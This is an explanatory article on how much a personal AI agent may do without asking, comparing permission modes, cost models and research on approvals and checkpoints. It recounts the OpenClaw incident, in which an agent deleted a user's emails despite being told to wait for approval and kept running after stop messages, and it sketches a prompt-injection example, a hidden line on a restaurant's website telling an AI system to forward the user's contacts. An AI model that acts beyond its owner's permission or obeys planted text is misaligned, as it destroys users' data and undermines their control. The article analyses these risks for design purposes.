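# How much a personal AI agent may do without asking, and who should set the default

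## The three modes and what a default is

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for one person, with access to their accounts, devices or money. An ordinary chatbot can recommend a restaurant, while an agent with a calendar, a messaging account and a payment card can book the table, pay the deposit and write to the guests. Someone has to decide which of those steps the agent may take without asking its owner.

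Suppose a woman wants to have dinner with five friends a week from Friday. One of them is vegetarian. The restaurant she has in mind takes a deposit of £20 a head, refundable until noon the day before.

In advise-only mode, her agent suggests or drafts, and she does the rest. It looks through her calendar, proposes half past seven, checks the menu for vegetarian dishes and drafts a message to the group. She pastes the message into the chat, fills in the booking form and types her card number. If the agent has mixed up two Fridays, she has a fair chance of noticing because she enters the date herself. She may also put off booking until the weekend and find the restaurant full.

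In ask-then-act mode, the agent prepares an action and carries it out only after she approves it. It fills in the form and sends her an approval prompt, a message in which an agent asks a person to allow or deny an action. The prompt shows a table for six on Friday at 7.30 and a £120 charge to her card, and she taps "allow". Another prompt shows her the message to her friends. She now has to tap only twice, but she sees only what the prompts show, and she may well approve the payment without learning that the refund has a deadline.

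In act-then-notify mode, the agent acts first and reports afterwards. On the train home, she reads that she has a table, that a £120 deposit has left her account and that four friends have said yes. If the date is wrong, she can still get the deposit back, but she also has to write to the four friends, who have put the evening in their diaries.

Two variants fall between these modes. With plan approval, the agent lists all its steps and the person approves the list once. This replaces several prompts with one, but the person has to approve steps whose details nobody knows yet. For example, she approves a booking at the Italian restaurant near the station, but it is full, so the agent books the Greek one next door. Whether her approval covered that change is open to interpretation, and the agent decides.

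The other variant gives the agent freedom inside a limit, such as £150 or the next two hours. A spending limit is one example of a standing rule, which someone sets in advance (allow, ask or never) for all later actions of one kind. Limits suit things that come in units. A £150 cap limits the loss on a booking whatever the agent gets wrong, but if the agent may send three messages a day, the cap doesn't restrict what it writes in them.

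### Ability, access and permission

Arguments about agents often confuse what an agent can do with what it has access to and what it may do without asking. An agent might be able to negotiate a group discount but have no card to pay with, or it might have a card but need to ask before every charge.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) relies on this separation. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which they can choose deliberately for a given model, set of tools and environment. Its example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can run in the background all day without supervision and so have high autonomy, though it could do very little to anyone. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback can do more but has less autonomy.

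Security engineers make nearly the same distinctions when they trace the causes of damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation's list of risks for language-model applications, gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In the dinner errand, a booking tool that can also cancel her other reservations has excessive functionality. A card with no spending cap is an excessive permission when the job needs £120. Paying without any check would be excessive autonomy.

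Each of these faults has a different fix. Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends strictly limiting a model's tools and permissions, and requiring human approval for all high-impact operations. Removing access is more robust than requiring approval, because an agent without the card cannot lose the deposit even if it fails to ask. The mode matters only for actions the agent can still take.

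Access also limits what an outsider can achieve by prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for an instruction. A restaurant's website might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI system to forward its user's contact list to a certain address. An agent that followed it would make a strange suggestion in advise-only mode and show a strange approval prompt in ask-then-act mode. In act-then-notify mode, it would send the list before the user knew about it.

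### Domains, and what makes an action risky

A domain is a group of actions with the same kind of consequence. Three domains, financial, physical and social, cover most of what a personal agent does. Paying the deposit is a financial action. If the woman had cooked at home, her agent might have turned on the oven or unlocked the front door for an early guest, which are physical actions. Writing to her friends is a social action because it changes what other people know about her or expect from her. Since one errand can involve all three domains, a single setting for the whole agent is usually too coarse.

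Actions in the same domain can still differ in risk. A refundable deposit and a bank transfer to a stranger are both financial, but they differ in four other properties.

One is whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA, the Singapore authority for information technology and media, includes reversibility among the factors in its 2026 framework for agentic AI, alongside the scope of an agent's actions and its level of autonomy. Choosing a mode sets the level of autonomy, so only the other two factors can guide that choice. Reversibility matters most for act-then-notify. If the agent reports that £120 has left the account, she can get the money back only while the restaurant still gives refunds. A message is harder to undo, because her friends will have read the original before she can send a correction.

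It also matters who bears the loss. If the agent books the wrong night, she loses her own deposit. But if it tells the restaurant about a friend's medical condition to explain a dietary request, the friend bears the loss without having chosen the setting. Her approval establishes only what she herself is willing to risk.

Then there is the time available. The last table on a Friday may go in ten minutes, and a burst pipe does damage by the second. Ask-then-act is only as fast as the person who answers, and an answer that comes after the table has gone is the same as a refusal. (Interruptions have a cost of their own, which depends on how often the agent asks.)

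The last property is whether the person can judge the action from a prompt. A prompt on a phone screen can show a price, a date and a number of guests, but not the months of conversation the person would need to judge whether a joke in the message to the group will hurt the friend who has just lost her job. Even when the prompt is complete, the person has to pay attention to it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the ministry's announcement of the same framework, warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past.

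These properties do not always favor the same mode. Closing a water valve is urgent and easy to reverse, so acting first does little harm. A message declining an invitation can wait, no one can take it back, and the user can read all of it in a prompt, so asking makes sense. The choice is harder when an action is both urgent and final, such as taking the last table at a restaurant with a nonrefundable deposit. In that case, a limit she set beforehand helps more than a prompt or a report.

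### Older scales of automation

Engineers drew up scales of this sort long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and no robot could do the job alone, so the practical course was to divide the work between an operator on the surface and a computer.

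Their scale has ten levels, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does it and decides whether to tell anyone. At the lower levels the computer offers options or recommends one, as an advise-only agent does. At level five it carries out its chosen action if the human approves, which is ask-then-act. At level seven it acts and then always informs the human, which is act-then-notify. Level six matches none of the three modes. The computer announces what it is about to do and gives the human time to stop it, as an agent would if it wrote "I'll book at six unless you object". This treats silence as consent, so it works only if the person sees the message in time.

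A single scale of automation does not show which part of a job the computer has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished four functions that a system can automate, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

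The three modes differ mainly in the last of those functions. An advise-only agent may have read every calendar and menu before it shows its owner three restaurants, and by then it has done most of the choosing. She keeps the power to act but has given up much of her control over the options, perhaps without noticing.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role at each: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine the same model, with the same tools and computer, handling a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022 at every level.

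As an operator, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis and can take over the agent's part at any point. A consultant reviews the plan and answers questions about sources and preferences, but may have no way to take control directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed, for example because a password is missing, or when it needs approval for something consequential. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

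These levels are sketches, and the paper reports no test of whether people fare better at one than at another. Others now use the terms. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher levels. The table below compares the roles of Feng and colleagues with the three modes.

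| User's role | What the user does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work; calls on the agent or approves what it proposes | Advise-only, with some ask-then-act |
| Collaborator | Edits a shared plan, does part of the work, can take over | Plan approval |
| Consultant | Reviews the plan, gives preferences, requests changes | Plan approval, with further questions along the way |
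| Approver | Clears consequential actions and removes obstacles | Ask-then-act for some actions, no prompt for the rest |
| Observer | Reads a log; can switch the agent off | Act-then-notify, without the notice |

The three modes match the scale only loosely. Ask-then-act, for example, appears near both ends, because an operator approves every action the agent proposes, while an approver sees only the consequential ones. The user can decide in advance which actions count as consequential, for instance by asking for a prompt at every login screen. Otherwise the agent must recognise them itself, and Feng and colleagues list how it could do so among their open questions.

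The modes, by contrast, do not distinguish a user who acts as a collaborator and can take over the work from one who acts as a consultant and can only comment on it. A consultant's answers also do not count as approvals. For example, a user who answers "somewhere quiet" has stated a preference but has not authorised a payment.

The observer's log is a poor match for act-then-notify, which requires the agent to send a report. A person who never opens the log learns nothing from it. An observer also cannot correct the agent except by switching it off, whereas the woman on the train can tell her agent to cancel the table.

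The largest mismatch is that a role describes how a person works with an agent on a whole task, while a mode applies to one kind of action. One agent might read a calendar without asking, request approval for a payment, and draft a condolence message but never send it. Calling that agent level three or level four would hide these differences, which are what its owner cares about.

The terms "consultant" and "collaborator" can also confuse readers who move between frameworks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, places the five user roles beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), which applies those two terms to the AI. On that scale, an AI collaborator has more autonomy than an AI consultant. When the terms describe the user instead, the agent has more autonomy with a consultant than with a collaborator, because a user who only consults leaves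 more of the work to the agent.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The result is the least help the agent needs, which is easy to confuse with how much it is permitted to do alone. If an agent can book a table alone nine times in ten, its owner may still want to see every payment.

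### What a default is and who can set one

A default permission is the mode that applies to a kind of action until someone changes it. Any agent that can take an action has a default for that action, even if its maker never considered it. For example, if an agent pays without asking when first installed, its default for payments is to act without asking.

The vendor normally sets the default first and decides which settings to offer. The user can then change the default as far as those settings allow, either for a whole kind of action or under a condition, such as a prompt for any payment above £50. A regulator can prescribe the default for certain actions. It can also impose a floor, a minimum protection that neither the vendor nor the user can switch off. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may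 operate.

A default and a floor can apply to the same payment. A vendor might set the dinner agent to ask before every charge, and its owner might change that so it asks only about charges above £50. If the law required a prompt whenever an agent paid someone new, the agent would still have to ask her about a £20 deposit at a restaurant she had never used.

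## When asking is worth the interruption

In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built LookOut, an email assistant for Outlook, the company's email and calendar program. Each time a user opened a message, LookOut chose whether to do nothing, ask a question or act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used LookOut to show how a program could work out whether interrupting its user was worthwhile.

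If a message proposed lunch next Tuesday, LookOut could work out the date, open the calendar and fill in an appointment, which the user then corrected or saved. When it couldn't determine the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. The user saved a few clicks if the guess was right and got an unwanted window if it was wrong. A wrong payment does far more harm, but the same weighing of benefit against harm applies.

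### How LookOut chose

When the user opened a message, LookOut first estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. It used a text classifier, which sorts messages by their wording. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could also keep learning by storing a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

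A missed chance to help and an unwanted action may not be equally bad, so the decision to act depends on more than the probability that the user wants help. Horvitz therefore gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: LookOut acts when the user wants help, acts when the user doesn't, or does nothing in either case. If g is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of acting is g times the value of a wanted action, plus (1 − g) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. LookOut should act when g is above the threshold at which the two expected values are equal.

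Asking adds two more values, one for a question about something the user wants and one for a needless question. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, and a useful question is usually worth a little less than doing the task without asking. The figures in this table are invented but fit that pattern.

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
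| Ask | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Act | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Doing nothing is then worth 0.75 − 0.5g, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.25g, and acting is worth g. Doing nothing and asking are worth the same when g is 0.2, and asking and acting are worth the same when g is 0.8. With these values, LookOut would do nothing when g is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, so the program can act when it is less sure. LookOut came with default values, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly.

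If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. A system at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale would instead go ahead if the user didn't respond.

### Comparing a prompt with a notice

LookOut had to infer whether its user wanted anything. A personal AI agent usually has an instruction, so the doubt is more often about whether a particular action is right. If its owner asks for a birthday present, for example, it may choose the wrong size or address. Its mistakes can also do more harm than LookOut's, because LookOut's user still had to save the appointment.

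The comparison below is this reference's own and adapts Horvitz's approach to that situation. It needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong
- q, the share of wrong actions that the person stops at a prompt
- r, the share of the loss that the person recovers by reading a notice and undoing the action
- c, the cost of a prompt, including the delay
- n, the cost of a notice

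In ask-then-act mode, the person always pays c and suffers the loss when the action is wrong and the prompt fails to stop it. The average cost is c + p(1 − q)L. In act-then-notify mode it is n + p(1 − r)L. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is cheaper when

pL(q − r) > c − n.

The left side is the extra loss that a prompt prevents, and the right side is the extra attention it takes. If people recover more by undoing mistakes than they prevent at prompts, r is larger than q and the left side is negative. Asking is then worse, however large L is, unless a prompt takes less attention than a notice.

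Advise-only mode has a different expected loss, w + eL, where w is the person's own labour and e is the chance that the person gets the action wrong. Some of those errors will come from following the agent's mistaken suggestions.

This example uses invented figures to compare a refundable €20 purchase with a public post that would do €500 of damage if it were wrong. In both cases the agent is wrong one time in twenty (p = 0.05), and the person stops 60% of wrong actions when prompted (q = 0.6). Returning the purchase recovers 90% of the loss (r = 0.9), while deleting the post recovers 10% (r = 0.1). A prompt costs €0.50 of someone's time and a notice €0.10. Doing the job by hand costs €2 and goes wrong one time in a hundred.

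| Mode | Refundable purchase | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Advise-only | €2.00 + €0.20 = €2.20 | €2.00 + €5.00 = €7.00 |
| Ask-then-act | €0.50 + €0.40 = €0.90 | €0.50 + €10.00 = €10.50 |
| Act-then-notify | €0.10 + €0.10 = €0.20 | €0.10 + €22.50 = €22.60 |

For the purchase, the agent should buy first and report afterwards. If the shop stops taking returns, r falls to zero and a prompt prevents €0.60 of expected loss for €0.40 of extra attention, so asking is slightly better.

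For the post, asking costs less than half as much as notifying, and would still be cheaper if people caught only 12% of bad posts. Notifying would be the better choice only if the agent made fewer than one mistake in 625 posts. Advise-only is cheaper still, because people miss 40% of bad posts even when asked, which leaves an expected loss of €10 per post. But if the person made two mistakes in a hundred instead of one, advise-only would cost €12 and asking would be cheaper.

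The formula assumes that someone who approves a wrong action bears the whole loss, but a person who approves the wrong jumper can still send it back. If the agent also sends a notice after an approved action, asking is worthwhile when pLq(1 − r) > c. The left side is €0.06 for the purchase and €13.50 for the post, and a prompt costs €0.50, so it is still better to notify after the purchase and ask before the post.

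### Estimating the quantities

The agent is an unreliable source for p. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models questions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and let each model either act on its answer or pass the case to a human. Under their rule, the model should hand over the case when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L. This is a special case of the comparison above, with a human who catches every error (q = 1), no undoing (r = 0) and no notice.

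The models handed over cases at very different points. One began deciding for itself when it had about a 53% chance of being right, while others still preferred to hand over most cases at 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold. On average the models were right 75% to 80% of the time, but their behaviour implied estimates of their own accuracy ranging from 76% to 97%. Training one of them to calculate the costs made its choices almost perfect, but only when the researchers also supplied its accuracy. None of the eight is a current flagship model, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better. Still, a vendor can estimate p more reliably from records of an agent's past errors than from the agent's own confidence.

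A value of q well below 1 is realistic, since participants approved many actions that nobody had requested in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

In the debate over acting first, people disagree most about the value of r. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it much easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action beforehand. In the terms above, they expect r to exceed q for many actions, provided the software can undo them. They concede that this doesn't work for an email sent to the wrong person, and suggest limiting what the agent can reach in such cases, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. That reduces L for the remaining actions.

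Some actions can also be only partly undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: someone has recorded it, the person or agent has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A public post fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it. A refund can also fall short, because it doesn't make up for a birthday present that arrives late.

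An agent's action can get harder to undo as time passes. In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the saved original. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that first checked for later changes preserved that work, but left the agent's mistake for a human to fix.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based on these distinctions. An agent may act first and notify the user afterward when it can restore the earlier state. When it can only compensate for the change at a known cost, it should ask or stay within a budget approved in advance. It should ask every time before an action that is hard to reverse, and it should never take an irreversible action autonomously. This policy gives the same result as the comparison for the public post, but it requires a prompt or a budget for the purchase. The two differ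 because Waghmare and Sufi's classes leave out the size of the loss and the chance of error, and they acknowledge that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity. A spending limit of €20 a day would satisfy both approaches.

People can readily estimate the costs of prompts and notices in dollars. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption, and found them comfortable answering. The amount depended on what they were doing and the kind of interruption. In one example from their system, a phone call was the most expensive and a small silent alert the cheapest. So c and n vary over the day, and an agent can spare the user's attention by holding a prompt that isn't urgent.

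The wording of a question matters as well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of attention, then adds up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, a limit of one to three questions reduced the attention required by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their score with unlimited questions.

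Those limits didn't apply to identity checks or mandatory confirmations. The result therefore supports cutting optional questions, such as which colour the person prefers, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely skip a mandatory confirmation before a payment.

Other researchers have tried to make the agent do this weighing itself. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the expected gain from a question with the mental effort of answering it, and reports that the method matched or beat hand-tuned rules in four kinds of task. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to customer service, the agents took up slightly more attention than they did with no limit, and scored lower on the tasks. A fixed limit was cruder but saved far more attention, though it lowered task scores somewhat more.

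### What the comparison leaves out

The loss L leaves out harm to other people, such as a friend whose medical condition the agent discloses. Including it would favour asking, or advise-only, but the user has little reason to do so. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that can stay silent, ask, assist or act, counts harm to privacy separately from the harms of interruption and wrong execution.

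People also refuse correct actions. Someone who doesn't recognise a shop's trading name may block a legitimate payment for a present, which then arrives late. If p is the probability that an action is wrong, f is the share of correct actions that people refuse and B is the benefit lost each time, these refusals add an average of (1 − p)fB to the cost of each prompt. Because most actions are correct, even a small f can matter. With p at 0.05, f at 0.02 and B at €20, wrongful refusals add €0.38 per prompt, nearly as much as the prompt's own cost.

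The formula also fails when there is an attacker, because p is no longer a stable error rate. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page will try it on many agents and choose an action that looks ordinary in an approval prompt. The wrong actions then come in large numbers, and they are the ones people are least likely to stop.

One response is to have the agent decide whether to ask based on what it has already read. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on recordings of past agent runs. Once the agent had read data, including web pages, it needed approval for any action that could send information out, unless the destination was on an approved list. The rule would have prompted the user before the attacker's action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. It added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. Nobody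 was there to answer the prompts, so the test measures how often the rule would ask but not q.

Finally, q depends on how many prompts a person sees. People pay less attention to approval prompts as they repeat, which is called approval fatigue, so a needless prompt about a purchase can make a useful one about a post less effective. If q for posts falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the cost of asking about each post rises from €10.50 to €15.50. The right mode for one kind of action therefore depends on the modes chosen for all the others.

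### Choosing when to check a long task

The comparison treats each action separately, but many errands take dozens of steps. An agent that puts the wrong item in a shopping basket at step three may choose a delivery slot and apply a voucher before anyone checks. Asking after every step would be slower than doing the job by hand. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines where to put the checks.

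The study began with eight people supervising three agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, including travel planning and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked seeing the result only at the end. They didn't want to approve every step either, and one said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself."

To deal with errors, most participants checked the final result, then searched the history from the start for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. In five of the 40 trials, people missed an error. Some saw that something had gone wrong in a cooking game but expected the agent to correct itself.

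Zhou and colleagues modeled this routine to find the checks that give the lowest expected total time. They assume that each step has some probability of being correct and that one error makes everything after it wrong. If every step is 90% reliable, the chance that ten in a row are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

For each possible next check, the model adds up:

- the time to confirm the result so far
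- if the result is right, the expected time for the rest of the task
- if it is wrong, the time to find the first error, correct it, redo the steps from there and finish, averaged over all the places where that error could be

The model works backwards from the last step, so it has already calculated the best schedule for the later steps when it evaluates an earlier check. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when steps were at most 70% reliable, and only one check, at the end, when they were 99% reliable.

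In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the game and 7.5% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

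Extra checks cut the time by about 29% when an error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The researchers had planted an error in every run they compared. The average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, because extra checks only add time when the agent makes no mistake, and it would be smaller still with a more reliable agent.

The assumption that errors persist is also too strong for many tasks. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Checking with someone straight after such an error would interrupt them about a problem the agent was about to fix. But an agent that sends an email to the wrong address can't undo it by noticing the mistake afterwards.

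These checks differ from approval prompts because the user reviews steps the agent has already finished, so they can stop an error from spreading but can't prevent the step that caused it. The model also measures only time, so an hour spent redoing a spreadsheet counts as worse than a message that takes a second to send and ruins a friendship. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

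Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that looked easy, such as filling a shopping basket, yet the agent often got those wrong. People who set the frequency of checks by how hard a task looks would therefore check their shopping too rarely. A vendor can use its error records to correct this, but only the user knows how much a wrong delivery would matter on the day of a party.

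## An agent told to ask first that deleted an inbox

The comparison of prompts and notices assumes that an agent in ask-then-act mode will ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told her agent to wait for her approval before changing anything in her email. The agent deleted more than 200 messages without asking.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and works with their email, calendar and other accounts. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini. She tried it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where mistakes mattered little, and it worked well. Then she moved it to her real inbox. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she recalls telling it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

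Yue's screenshots show that the agent searched the inbox in batches, then set out to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on a list to keep. At 6 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then told it to stop and do nothing, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

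### What is known about the cause

Yue attributes the deletion to compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to save space. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and that her instruction was lost in the process. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public has no session logs, no full transcript and no investigation by OpenClaw to check her account against. When someone on X suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the lines of that kind she could find, but might have missed one.

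Other accounts differ from Yue's. Her original post gives no number of emails; the figure of more than 200 comes from TechBriefly (2026). Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. CoClaw reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which is close to the opposite of what she said in her reply on X. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) blames the agent for ignoring her rule, whereas Yue believes the agent no longer had the rule.

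### How compaction can drop an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the whole conversation, including every email the agent has opened. When space runs short, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages intact, according to its *Context Window & Compaction* (2026).

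Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each email takes up 1,000. A test inbox of 50 emails fills a quarter of it, so compaction never happens. In a real inbox with thousands of emails, it could go like this:

1. Yue's instruction enters the conversation first, before any email.
2. The agent reads 180 emails, and the conversation reaches 90% of the limit.
3. The program summarises the older messages, which include her instruction.
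4. The summary records that the user wants to clear out her inbox, that the agent has read 180 emails and that 40 of them are worth keeping. It leaves out that she wanted to approve deletions.
5. The model continues from the summary and the latest messages. It now has a goal and a list, and nothing in its window tells it to wait.

Everything in that summary is true, which makes the omission hard to spot. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the test couldn't have revealed the problem no matter how long it ran.

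Developers can make such a loss less likely. OpenClaw could already save notes to disk before compacting. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, describes an option to tell the model what the summary should preserve. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its own memory to show her a plan and get explicit approval. A saved rule may survive compaction, but the model still has to read and follow it.

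The agent may have carried on after Yue told it to stop because OpenClaw didn't recognise her messages as stop commands. This is a likelier explanation than compaction, because the messages were recent. According to 3DTested, readers told her that a plain "stop" was hard-coded into the program. She had typed longer phrases. On 25 February, two days after her post, OpenClaw (2026) released an update with more stop phrases. The release notes list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which she had used, but don't mention her. A phrase still has to stand alone to count as a stop command.

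### An instruction and an enforced permission

"Don't action until I tell you to" is a request to the model, and it works only while it is in the model's context window and the model follows it. An enforced permission is a limit applied by software outside the model, so it holds even if the model loses or ignores its instructions. If the software blocks every deletion until the owner approves it, a model that has lost the instruction can still attempt a deletion, but the attempt only triggers an approval prompt.

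The instruction to ask first may have dropped out of a summary, a leftover line about being proactive may have outweighed it, or the model may have disregarded it. A check outside the model would have caught the deletions in each case, so the exact cause matters less to someone deciding how to set up an agent. It matters more to developers, because a better summary would fix only the first fault.

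The incident is also limited as evidence about ask-then-act, because no approval prompt ever reached Yue. Nobody knows whether she would have read one properly or tapped "allow" out of habit. She had asked for ask-then-act, but the agent was able to act without asking. One case shows that this can happen without an attacker, even to someone who works on AI safety, but not how often. Nobody counted the inboxes that OpenClaw tidied as instructed, and this one became famous partly because of Yue's job. Fortune (2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views.

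### The same clean-up with limits outside the model

OpenClaw offered enforced approvals before the incident. By 18 January, OpenClaw (2026) had documented a file of rules on the owner's computer that determines which commands may run. Yue didn't say in her posts how she had set these rules.

Her agent searched Gmail through a command-line program called gog. A rule allowing gog would cover everything it can do, including any deletions. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a narrower rule, which allows a program only with certain arguments. The owner could allow "gog gmail search" and have everything else trigger a prompt. The agent could then read and sort the whole inbox without asking, but it would need her approval the first time it tried to delete something. If no prompt could reach her, or she didn't answer in time, OpenClaw would block the command by default.

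An approval in OpenClaw covers only the exact command shown, so an agent can't get approval to delete 20 messages and then delete 200. But a command containing 200 message numbers doesn't tell the owner which emails will be deleted, and 200 separate prompts would wear her out, so she would need one readable list with senders and subjects. Even a well-written rule may leave the agent another way to do what it forbids. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that denying the agent its file-writing tool doesn't make its shell commands read-only.

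Yue first asked the agent only to read her email and suggest what to remove, so a read-only connection to the mailbox would have been enough. She could have granted more access after seeing its suggestions.

A recoverable bin also protects the owner if the agent may move messages there but not empty it, because she can restore anything deleted by mistake until the bin clears itself. This brings r from the earlier comparison, the share of the loss she can recover, close to 1, so the agent can reasonably delete old newsletters first and report afterwards. The bin doesn't help if she finds an invitation there only after the event. The word "trash" in the agent's commands suggests that Yue's emails may have gone somewhere recoverable, but neither Willison nor Windows Central reports whether she got them back.

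She also needs a stop control that bypasses the conversation, such as a button on her phone that halts the program or disconnects it from the mailbox. Typed messages are a poor substitute if the program passes them to the model as more text to consider. At one deletion a second, an agent would delete 180 emails in the three minutes between Yue's first question and her last message. Stopping it sooner would save the remaining emails, but she could recover the deleted ones only from the bin.

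### Later changes to OpenClaw

Apart from the new stop phrases, the main change was an optional form of automated review, in which a second model checks each action and runs it, blocks it or passes it to the person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a post online by the end of May 2026, explains that commands on the owner's list run at once and a reviewing model checks the rest. At launch, that model could approve a single low-risk command, and it passed anything doubtful to the owner.

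The reviewer might not have saved Yue's inbox. According to the post, the reviewer receives the command, the folder where the command runs and some technical details. Her instruction to wait isn't on that list, so the reviewer would have had to recognise a mass deletion as risky without it.

The developers wrote that they were not changing the default. By July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended automated review for coding agents, but according to the documentation on approvals, commands on the owner's own machine still run with full access and no prompts by default. Commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, are blocked by default. Fortune noted that the first task OpenClaw's website advertised was clearing an inbox. Someone who installs it for that purpose, changes no settings and types "ask me first" is relying on that instruction alone.

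### How other systems handle permissions

Researchers have proposed many ways to give users firmer control over agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let each user have their own rules, and divides the process of controlling an agent into three stages. In specification, the user states what the agent may do. In derivation, the system turns that statement into a rule it can apply. In enforcement, the system detects violations while the agent runs.

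| Stage | For an inbox | Approaches among the 21 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The owner writes "never delete anything without asking" | Six accept ordinary language; five take no rule from the user at all; the others use fixed choices, security labels, structured rules or code |
| Derivation | The system turns the sentence into a rule about delete commands | Some apply the user's rule exactly as given; in others a model translates it, or predicts it from the task |
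| Enforcement | The system checks each command against the rule | Twelve use deterministic checks, which always treat the same case in the same way, or ask the user; most of the others involve a model |

Their list of enforcement methods includes a "no enforcement" category, where the system relies on "best-effort compliance from the agent". Yue's instruction fits that category.

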